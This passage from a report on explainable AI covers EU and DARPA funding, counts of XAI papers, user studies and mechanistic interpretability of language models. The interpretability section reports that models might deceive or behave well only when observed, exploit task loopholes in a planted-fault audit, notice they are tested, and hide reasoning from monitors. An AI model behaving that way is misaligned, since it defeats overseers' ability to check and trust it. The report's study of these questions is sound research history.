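Other EU grants have used a simpler idea of trust. DEXIM, a project on systems that describe images, starts from the concern that people do not come to trust opaque systems, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. More recently, the EU has tended to combine explainability with other aims. One 2024 funding topic, now closed, covered both robustness and explainability, according to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU money. Applicants could propose new kinds of neural network, systems that combine learning with reasoning,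 or almost any other approach that might improve the two. A team could probably have won this money without planning to study how people understand explanations.

### What happens when the money ends

CHIST-ERA asked each project for a yearly scientific report and a presentation at an annual seminar. At the 2024 seminar, held on a ferry between Helsinki and Stockholm, the explainable AI projects prepared a joint account of their results. These requirements were light compared with DARPA's, which included monthly reports and source code. The panel had judged the teams' proposals, but CHIST-ERA's rules included no common evaluation of the finished explanations, and teams largely chose how to assess their own results.

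That freedom probably makes open calls better at producing negative results, provided that researchers are willing to publish them. MUCCA's researchers could report as a finding that existing methods did not serve scientists well, whereas a DARPA contractor whose methods confused users had to explain this to the agency at the next review.

CHIST-ERA's weakness is that it chooses two new topics every year, so a successful team could not simply apply for a second round on explainable AI. A few months before its grant ended, the GraphNEx team was still discussing who would maintain its software in the long term. The projects' joint presentation on the ferry also raised the difficulty of putting results to use. By contrast, DFG reviewers visited TRR 318 in September 2025, as its *Jahresrueckblick 2025* (2025) records, and the centre had its new grant two months later.

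CHIST-ERA required teams to place their publications in open archives and encouraged them to share data. ANTIDOTE's exam questions may outlast much of the software from the call, because other researchers can use them without anyone keeping a program running.

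## How many papers there are, and how many test explanations on people

By the early 2020s, the literature on explainable AI was too large for one person to read, so researchers began counting the papers. Their totals differ widely, partly because people who work on explanation use different terms for it.

Two studies counted explainable AI papers in Scopus, a large database of research papers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI", or words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". *Multiplex coupling* (2026) counted only English journal articles with "XAI" or "explainable AI" in the title, and found 3,629. The smaller total leaves out conference papers, which include much of the best-known work in computer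 science, such as the paper that introduced LIME.

A small change in the search term can affect the count even more. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the Web of Science database had 1,963 publications for 2024 on "explainable artificial intelligence" and only 64 on "interpretable artificial intelligence". People who work on interpretable models usually write "machine learning" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the second figure understates how much work is done on them. A Scopus search described in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) found 8,097 publications for 2025 alone that contained both "interpretable" and "machine learning", though many of them probably mention interpretability only in passing.

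The newest general count is smaller than most of these. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, took 3,000 records from the free database OpenAlex and kept 1,521. The papers they kept average 123 citations each, which is very high for a field where most papers are recent. The round figure of 3,000 and the high average suggest that they worked with a selection of well-cited papers, although they do not describe one. They found very few papers before 2018, a slow rise from 2019 and a steep one after 2020.

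### Older work under other names

*Multiplex coupling* searched for articles from 2015 onward, but the earliest it found is from 2017, which makes the field appear to have begun the year after DARPA's call. Such counts omit MYCIN and XPLAIN because their builders never used the phrase "explainable AI".

Reviewers can find older papers by following reference lists backwards. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: a Systematic Review*, Vilone and Longo (2020) started with almost 200 papers from Google Scholar and followed their references, then the references of those papers, until they found nothing new. Their final set of about 350 papers goes back to the 1970s. This method finds only the older work that later authors still cited, so it undercounts papers from the early decades.

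A historian who starts from DARPA or LIME could also easily miss whole research communities, such as fuzzy logic. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* attributes about a third of contributions to fuzzy logic researchers, who write rules with vague terms such as "fairly high income".

For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), Jacovi first searched for papers that matched at least two of twenty keywords. Jacovi required two because "Xai" is also a personal name. The search found 3,101 papers, and nearly all of those in a random sample were relevant. Jacovi then added papers from other researchers' handmade reading lists and from the citations of papers already found. The collection reached 5,199 papers by the end of 2022, of which the keyword search had found only about 60%.

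### Growth outside computer science

Computer scientists wrote most of the papers in Jacovi's collection, and their output grew steadily. In other fields, growth was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and the number of medical papers rose exponentially. The share of papers with authors from at least two fields also grew, apart from an unusual result for 2016.

This looks like progress towards the mixing of disciplines that workshop organisers wanted, though Jacovi took each paper's field from an online service, and some of the labels are plainly wrong. The service labels Goodman and Flaxman's paper on European law as mathematics, and a technical paper on calculating which inputs matter to a neural network as psychology. Jacovi also found that computer scientists working on explanation cited the field's psychologists more often than the psychologists cited them. This may exaggerate how much computer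 scientists learned from psychologists, because some papers labelled psychology are technical.

The result for medicine is easier to believe. Medical researchers cited computer scientists far more than the reverse, as one would expect if they were applying tools that computer scientists had built.

### What caused the growth

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Only five were from 2014 and three from 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016, with a large jump in 2018.

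| Year | Law and funding | Growth in papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR, Goodman and Flaxman announce a right to explanation, and DARPA publishes its call | Conference papers start to rise, and other fields see a first spike |
| 2017 | DARPA's teams start work | Conference papers continue to rise |
| 2018 | The GDPR takes effect | Conference papers jump, and other fields see a second spike |
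| 2021 | DARPA's programme ends and CHIST-ERA's projects start | Other fields see a third spike |
| 2022 to 2024 | DARPA's programme is over | Yearly publications in Web of Science double from 934 to 1,963 |

DARPA's funding cannot explain the growth in 2016, because its teams did not start work until May 2017. The jump in 2018 is consistent with almost any explanation, since a paper from that year might come from a DARPA team, from someone worried about the GDPR, or from a student who had trained a neural network and wanted to know what it was doing.

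AI research as a whole was also growing fast. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) dates the rise in the number of AI researchers to 2015 and links it to government funding and demand from industry. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five of the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues searched published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Even if researchers had become no more interested in explanation, the number of papers on it should have risen about tenfold in that decade.

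Explanation seems to have taken a larger share of AI research over time. Nauta and colleagues' figures average four papers a year in 2014 and 2015 and about 70 a year from 2016 to 2020, although the comparison is uncertain because the starting number is so small. Nauta and colleagues suggest that researchers may not have been using terms such as "interpretability" at first, in which case some of the growth was only a change of vocabulary.

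Cause and effect may also run the other way, since funders tend to choose subjects that researchers are already excited about, as DARPA did when it pointed to LIME.

A better test would be to count the papers that acknowledge funding from DARPA and check whether they came before or after similar work by others. Jacovi's collection does not record funding, and neither do Shrinivasa and colleagues' results. DARPA is among Shrinivasa and colleagues' twenty most influential organisations, with three documents and 3,024 citations. But their ranking is based on where authors worked, so it shows that DARPA's own staff were widely cited and is a poor measure of how much research DARPA paid for.

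A rough calculation suggests that DARPA cannot have paid for most of the papers. The European Research Council's XAI project listed about 150 publications. If each of DARPA's twelve teams, including the psychologists, had published as many, they would have produced 1,800 papers, or about a tenth of the 18,254 that Suh and colleagues found. DARPA could still have had a larger influence by making the subject respectable and giving it a name.

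The subjects of the papers are more informative than their dates. If law had been the main cause, we would expect many papers on decisions about people, such as credit and hiring. The themes described in *Multiplex coupling* do include financial fraud, but they also include brain tumours, satellite images, chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and plant diseases, a subject the GDPR does not regulate. Several of these themes are tied to two popular tools, Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps, and Shapley explanations, which assign each input a share of the prediction. A researcher who has trained a model on a new set of images can add a saliency map with little extra work.

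This supports Vilone and Longo, who attribute the growth mainly to machine learning, especially deep learning. They also cite the law, saying that Article 22 of the GDPR introduces a right of explanation, although its list of safeguards does not include one. Two years later, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, still cited Goodman and Flaxman for the same right. Computer scientists seem to have mentioned the law more than they read about it. In Jacovi's collection, 44% of computer scientists' citations to legal papers went to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", and the listed percentages fit a total of only 54 such citations. The true number must be higher, since Goodman and Flaxman's paper is classified as mathematics, but it was probably still small for a field whose researchers so often gave the law as a reason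 for their work.

Deep learning is the most likely main cause of the growth in papers, because it produced both the opaque models and the people who wanted to understand them. DARPA and the GDPR probably made some of that growth happen sooner and gave authors reasons for their research that they could cite in their introductions.

### How many papers include a user study

Nauta and colleagues checked how the 312 papers that introduced a new method had evaluated it. In 33% of them, the only evidence was examples, such as a photograph of a dog with the dog highlighted. Of the 312 papers, 58% included some kind of measurement and 22% included a user study. Among those with a user study, 23% tested the method on experts in the relevant subject, which is about 16 papers.

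The share of papers that relied only on examples fell over the period, so evaluation was improving. Researchers were measuring more, but mostly with tests that a computer could run, and the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

Suh and colleagues found a far lower share. Of the 18,254 papers from their first search, they identified 128 (0.7%) that had tested explanations on people. To find them, they narrowed the total to the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people with a background in explainable AI scored each one, and 16 were set aside as off topic. Of the other 237, 109 had not tested the explanations on people.

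Several differences explain why one rate is about thirty times the other. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of every paper they counted, while Suh and colleagues read only those that passed the second search. That search did not include "user study", perhaps the most common name for this kind of experiment. A paper that mentioned "a user study with 120 participants" in its abstract, but used none of the listed phrases, would count as not having tested its explanations on people. The search also returned irrelevant papers, since authors often use "human feedback" to mean data for training a model.

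The two teams also counted different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced new methods at leading conferences, where reviewers can be demanding. Suh and colleagues also included papers that apply an existing method to new data or just discuss explainability, and such papers may have had nothing new to test.

The 0.7% is therefore a minimum rather than an estimate. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search could be imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%. Someone could settle the true rate by reading a few hundred of the 18,254 papers, chosen at random. Until then, 22% is the better figure for new methods at leading conferences, and the rate for the whole literature is probably between 0.7% and 22%.

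Writers can easily misstate how few papers test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues write that none of the papers in Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's 2017 survey included empirical testing, but Miller, Howe and Sonenberg reported that four of the papers evaluated their ideas on people.

They also found weaknesses in the 128 papers with human tests. Thirteen of the papers don't give the number of participants. Some researchers tested only two or three experts, and many used college students instead of the doctors or pilots the system was meant for. Some only asked participants whether they thought an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with one that was obviously worse.

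The number of user studies has grown, even if their share has not. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, 80 of them from 2019 or later. Only seven appeared in healthcare journals, so most doctors probably never saw the results.

### When researchers can do without users

Some explanations don't need a user study, and Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for testing without people. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a developer can produce thousands of versions of an explanation by changing a few settings. A method may also be too immature to show to anyone. The best argument is that people tend to prefer simple explanations that match what they already believe, so a false explanation can do well in a user study because people find it agreeable.

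People cannot answer some questions about the model by looking at an explanation. In one test, researchers replace the numbers inside a trained neural network with random ones and produce the saliency map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have shown what the network had learned. In another test, they remove inputs in order of their supposed importance and watch how the output changes. If a bank's software ranks the length of a loan as the most important input, changing the length should affect the score more than changing any other input.

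Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (it matches the model) and coherence (it matches what people know or expect). In 73 of the papers, researchers measured only one of these properties, often coherence. A correct explanation of the pneumonia model would have scored poorly on coherence, because it would have revealed the model's fault about asthma.

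Explanations for developers therefore need a test of correctness more than a survey of the public. But a correct explanation may still not help developers. Researchers could test whether it does by planting faults in a model and counting how many of them developers find with and without the explanation, much as the Oregon State team did with its game-playing program.

Suh and colleagues accept that scientists can use explanations to discover something about nature without testing them on people, because other experts can check the discovery itself. In other cases, they compare an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving. The comparison is fair for any paper whose authors claim to help doctors or loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim had similarly written in 2017 that tests without people work best once user studies have shown that people can understand the general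 type of explanation.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises and re-analyses the results of an influential 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. People who received AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no detectable improvement. Explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, which suggests that they mainly made people more likely to agree with it. The DARPA programme's managers had reported almost the opposite, that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong.

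Guo and colleagues split "appropriate trust" into how often people follow the AI overall and how well they choose when to follow it. They found that people in the 2021 experiment followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this did them little harm. By this account, telling people to be more sceptical would not have helped much. People needed a better way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the explanations did not provide it.

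People can also feel that they understand an AI system better while relying on it less wisely. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which explanations that included examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret. People who saw them also relied more on incorrect recommendations.

A single experiment can mislead, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many, is better evidence. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, different groups of people made decisions with or without help, and each decision was either right or wrong. Haag measured the difference between groups in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0 means no difference.

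Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They tested whether a person working with the AI did better than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. This is a harder test than whether explanations improve on plain AI advice. They also checked whether participants had received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each decision.

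| What the researchers compared | Source | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without the studies at high risk of bias | Haag | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Person with AI and explanations, no feedback, against the better of the two alone | Berger and colleagues | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
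| Person with AI and explanations, with feedback, against the better of the two alone | Berger and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The first two rows show how easily someone could oversell explanations. An effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with AI advice and explanations has about a 64% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person with no help. Nearly all of this benefit comes from the advice. If both people have the advice and only one has the explanations, the one with explanations has a 52% to 53% chance of doing better.

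Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for weaknesses such as poorly described random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect was 0.05 in the most reliable studies and 0.28 in the least reliable ones. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations, which the law favours more than most other types, had an average effect of −0.02, but this estimate was very uncertain.

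The effects varied between studies, and explanations may help in some tasks and do harm in others, so these results do not show that explanations are useless. Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers, and most of the explanations were post-hoc. The results are therefore a weak guide to how well people work with a rule list. An applicant contesting a refusal or a developer looking for a fault also has a different kind of task from those Haag included.

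Berger and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that in a typical experiment, people came for a single session, made about 30 decisions, had no practice and never learned whether they were right, so they could not find out when to trust the AI. When people using the AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, but this result is uncertain because it rests on only 24 of the 370 measurements.

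None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. But the idea is plausible and easy to test. If explanations work mainly when people can check the AI against results, they may help least in some of the uses researchers care most about, such as lending. A loan officer who approves a loan may wait years to find out whether the borrower repays, and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

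### Why researchers run so few user studies

An obvious reason so few papers test explanations on people is the effort involved. To run a good user study, a computer scientist has to recruit participants, often get ethical approval, and learn methods that aren't usually taught in machine learning. Testing the same explanation on a standard set of images requires only a computer.

The rewards for testing explanations on people do not make up for the effort, so a young researcher has more reason to write a survey or invent a method. Of the ten most cited works in Shrinivasa and colleagues' data, five are surveys or overviews, three introduce methods, and two argue about how the field should work. None is mainly an experiment on whether explanations help people. The LIME paper reports such experiments, but people cite it mainly for its method.

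Reviewers could insist on user studies, but they seem not to have done so. The share of papers with a user study did not rise between 2016 and 2020, as it should have if leading conferences had started to require them. Some authors claimed that their models were interpretable by design and therefore needed no evaluation, an assumption Lipton had disputed in 2016.

Incentives may also affect the studies that researchers do run. Haag read 221 papers in full after the first search and excluded 83 because they did not measure how well people performed a task, the most common reason for exclusion. Asking people whether they like an explanation is an easier way to get a good result. The link between weak methods and large effects also suggests that incentives may play a part, although Haag's statistical test found no sign that researchers were hiding disappointing results. Haag also asked authors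 for missing figures, and eight never replied.

Suh and colleagues want reviewers to challenge authors who claim explainability without evidence. That would help if reviewers asked for evidence that fits the claim, such as tests of doctors' diagnoses for a tool meant for doctors, or tests with planted faults for a tool meant for developers. If reviewers demanded a user study from everyone, authors could satisfy them by asking twenty students whether an explanation was clear.

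## Funding for the interpretability of large language models

In 2016, DARPA wanted to help intelligence analysts decide which of a program's alerts to investigate further. By 2025, the best-known argument for looking inside AI systems was about deciding whether a powerful model was safe to use at all. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, makes this argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

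### From helping a user to checking a model

A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody can read in those numbers why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei argues that a model could therefore learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers can question the model and watch how it behaves, but a deceptive model might behave well under observation. He compares questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable.

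This is a reply to LeCun's position in the 2017 debate that testing is what matters in the end. A language model might act differently because it is being tested, which a drug in a trial cannot do. But Amodei conceded that, as of April 2025, nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he blamed this partly on the inability to see inside the models. The missing evidence therefore could not be used to refute him or to persuade a sceptic that he was right.

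The older needs still appear in the essay. Amodei writes that lenders cannot legally use opaque models for mortgage decisions that they must explain, and that biologists learn little from accurate predictions they can't interpret. FICO made a similar point about lending in 2017. But Amodei discusses lending in only one sentence, and most of the essay is about misaligned or misused models. Developers would be the main readers of the explanations.

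### A feature found and then changed

Mechanistic interpretability starts from a neural network's neurons, simple units that each take a numerical value, called an activation, as the network processes an input. In early work on image models, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. They could also see how the two were connected, with the car neuron responding to wheels at the bottom of the object.

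Language models were harder. Most of their neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. Anthropic's team and others got around it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of recurring patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

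Here x is the list of activations at one point in a text, each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, so that a few features are enough to describe the activations at each point. To work out what a feature represents, researchers or another AI model look at the passages in which its f is high.

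One feature in a Claude model represented the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature can appear whenever a text mentions the bridge without affecting what the model writes, so Anthropic's researchers artificially amplified this one. The model then repeatedly brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affects the output. Listing the passages where it appears could not have shown this. The experiment is less informative about what the feature does at its normal strength. Switching it off while the model answers ordinary questions about San Francisco would be a better test of that.

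Features can also be linked into circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". This resembles a MYCIN trace, but MYCIN's traces covered every rule it used, while Anthropic's researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand. Amodei expects there to be millions. The company had also found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

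Anthropic also ran a test suited to explanations for developers. One team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei does not compare teams that had the tools with teams that did not, so his account does not show how much the tools helped.

### Company teams, charities and a separate community

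Much of this research takes place inside AI companies. Anthropic made it central from the start, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own teams. Amodei gives no budget for any of the three, but writes that Anthropic is investing in interpretability start-ups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agenda for the field. Its contributors came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profit groups such as EleutherAI, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Small companies have also begun to fund academic work. In autumn 2026 Mace AI funded a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*.

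Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, have also given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the sources. Another charity supports MATS, a training programme that has brought many newcomers into the field from outside machine learning. Many of the people this money supports worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which helps explain why the stated reasons for interpretability moved away from the needs of end users.

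The origin of the term "mechanistic interpretability" helps explain why the field developed separately from older research on explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who first used it publicly in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, the best-known tool of explainable AI, which researchers were starting to distrust.

The sharper conflict began in 2021, when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been examining the insides of these models since about 2016. They had had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018 and a track at their main conference since 2020. Many of the newcomers had never belonged to the NLP research community. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results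 on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. NLP researchers who read only conference papers often didn't know the other community existed.

The two groups therefore cited different work. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability began their accounts of language models with work from 2021 or 2022. One guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity and watch what changes. Two papers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing old methods.

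NLP researchers had spent years on probes, small models trained to read information such as grammar from a language model's activations. They found that many probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model, and learned to include proper comparisons. Apart from the question of credit, a newcomer whose reading starts with work from 2021 could easily miss that lesson.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strictest requires evidence about cause and effect inside the model. The Golden Gate experiment provides this evidence, but LIME does not because it alters only the inputs. The other three meanings cover any study of a model's internals, anything the newer community produces, and all research on interpreting AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe think NLP researchers increasingly accept the label because it brings students, money and attention.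 Much of their evidence for the quarrel between the groups comes from social media posts, and they did not count how often the groups cite each other.

A year later, *Unboxing the Black Box* described the same clash and gave the newcomers' defence, that their detailed accounts of mechanisms offer deeper insight than the earlier methods. But it reported that academics had not broadly adopted the term. The two papers may refer to different academics, since Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing about NLP.

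### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Companies keep the best large models secret, and even the open ones are expensive to run for university researchers who want to look inside them. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% were about models that scored below 40% on a common multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models were available by then. A model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, and few university groups have that hardware or the engineers to manage it.

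In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared resource led by David Bau at Northeastern University. NSF announced a grant of $9 million. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of federal awards, shows that NSF had committed $6,191,643 by August 2025 and that the project runs until April 2028. NSF's reasons for the grant included scientific curiosity, social effects, training for students, and safety.

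NDIF keeps large open models running on a supercomputer in Illinois. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change, and sends it to a model that many other people are using at the same time. In one example, the researcher gives a model from Meta the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to a high value. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The instruction takes three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't have to download the model.

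The computers are free for researchers with a US affiliation or an American collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. *eDIF* (Schacht, 2025) describes a smaller, compatible European system at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which 16 researchers from across Europe tried in a pilot study.

The NDIF grant averages $2.25 million a year over four years. That is close to the most DARPA had expected to pay a single development team in its explainable AI programme, and about a third of one percent of the more than $700 million that NSF now invests in AI annually, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. (NSF's web page on AI has that title because an executive order of September 2026 told the agency to adopt the term.) The grant is probably good value for a service that many groups can share. But NDIF can host only models that somebody has released. Outside researchers can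 send text to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and read the replies, but they cannot run the three-neuron experiment on them.

### What became of the AI Action Plan

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave DARPA the task of leading a programme on interpretability, on keeping AI systems under control and on making them resistant to attack, in collaboration with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan's reason, as quoted by the news site Breaking Defense, was that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI difficult to use where lives are at stake.

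AI Forge came out of a workshop that DARPA held in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA's guide for university applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out five problems under interpretability.

| Problem | What researchers should work out |
|---|---|
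| Causes inside the model | Which internal mechanisms produce a decision, and how they will behave under stress |
| Failures after many steps | What earlier event caused a failure, without access to the model's internals |
| Automated explanations | How to produce explanations for different kinds of user without misleading them |
| AI agents | Why a system that plans and uses tools took a particular series of actions |
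| AI for science | How to check results when the AI surpasses human experts |

The last of these has little to do with explanation in the usual sense. In the others, DARPA still wants to help operators predict what a system will do, as it did in 2016, but it now also wants auditors to be able to trace why an agent went wrong. It warns that automated tools could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust them too much. Lipton had the same worry about post-hoc explanations.

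In the letter *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), the programme manager, Matthew Marge, invited universities to describe by 22 June what they could offer. He expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. Somebody reposted the letter on LessWrong, one of the forums where mechanistic interpretability developed, and the newer community heard about the funding there. According to DARPA, nearly 130 universities and other institutions replied.

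Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website, gives the rules for the first round. Each university could submit one proposal, addressing one problem, with a budget of up to $1.5 million, excluding computing. A governing council invites the best teams to present in person and chooses the winners. They have 12 months to produce results and are expected to release them under open licences. New rounds should follow about every six months. The published answers to applicants' questions cover citizenship, patents and page limits, but not which disciplines a team should include, a subject that DARPA's 2016 terms did cover.

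By late August 2026, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA had done what the Action Plan asked, but thirteen months after the instruction it had only an agenda and a competition, and no research. The annual sums are similar to those in its earlier programme, whose teams had up to four years. A year is enough to test a method on a model, but very little time to recruit drone operators or analysts and find out whether the method helps them.

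### Whether the research can succeed in time

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035) researchers could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, as a doctor does with a brain scan. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates it would probably arrive before researchers could reliably diagnose its problems.

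To close the gap, Amodei suggested that more scientists join the field, that companies be required to disclose how they test their models, and that the US restrict chip exports to China, which might give the US a lead of one or two years to spend on safety. Even two extra years from 2027 would end before the earliest date on which he expected a reliable scan. His argument therefore works only if partial progress is useful, which he says it is. Anthropic set itself the more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

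Researchers at Google DeepMind had meanwhile become less confident that anyone would fully understand these models. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, discussed this change in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The researchers now hoped to identify perhaps 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and to rely on other safety methods for the rest. That would be very useful for finding ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring if the danger is a rare deceptive plan, which might be in the part that researchers miss.

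In late 2025 the team announced that it had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for a more practical approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real aim. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and to invent new ones only when those fail.

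Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from a rival company, Anthropic, which had studied whether a Claude model noticed that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations much as in the Golden Gate experiment, worked better than more complex methods.

One of the simple methods the team recommends is reading a model's written reasoning, but a model does not have to write down everything it works out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and gives grants for safety research, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This strengthens the case for studying their internal workings, provided the methods for doing so work.

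A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries. Newton could hardly have said in advance how mechanics would change the world, and a funder who demanded a practical test would have turned him away. The team accepts research driven by curiosity, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on it and to check the results on a proxy task. The history of explainable AI partly supports the team. People produced saliency maps for years before others randomised the networks and found that some maps barely changed. An early test would have saved a lot of work without stopping anyone from exploring.

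### When the companies pay and hold the models

Interpretability researchers depend on AI companies much more than most of the field's earlier researchers depended on their sponsors. DARPA paid for explanations but did not own the models that its teams explained. FICO chose the data for its challenge, then released them, so the Duke team could show that an opaque model was unnecessary. Anthropic employs the researchers and owns the model, so nobody outside the company can examine the model or check its 30 million features without Anthropic's permission.

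The companies also influence what other people study. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Anthropic's work often sets the direction for the whole community, as when its promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 led to a rush of similar papers. If Anthropic's researchers choose a poor method, much of the field may follow them, including researchers funded by charities or governments.

This has not stopped company researchers from publishing bad news. The Google DeepMind team publicly announced that its original goal was too ambitious, which a laboratory concerned only with its image would not have done. Developers also have good reasons to find faults in their own models before customers do. But a company that uses its own methods to argue that a model is safe enough to release has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from a reassuring answer. Amodei opposes laws that would require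 companies to examine their models in this way, arguing that the methods are too immature for anyone to know what to require. That is a fair point, but it leaves the choice of test with the company. He also writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that need explanations, so the company, like FICO, stands to profit from the need it describes.

DARPA argues that companies neglect the problems on its AI Forge list because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is plausible for classified networks and battlefield systems. But companies helped to write the list, and DARPA tells them on its web page that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. They will therefore have a say in how their own products are checked.

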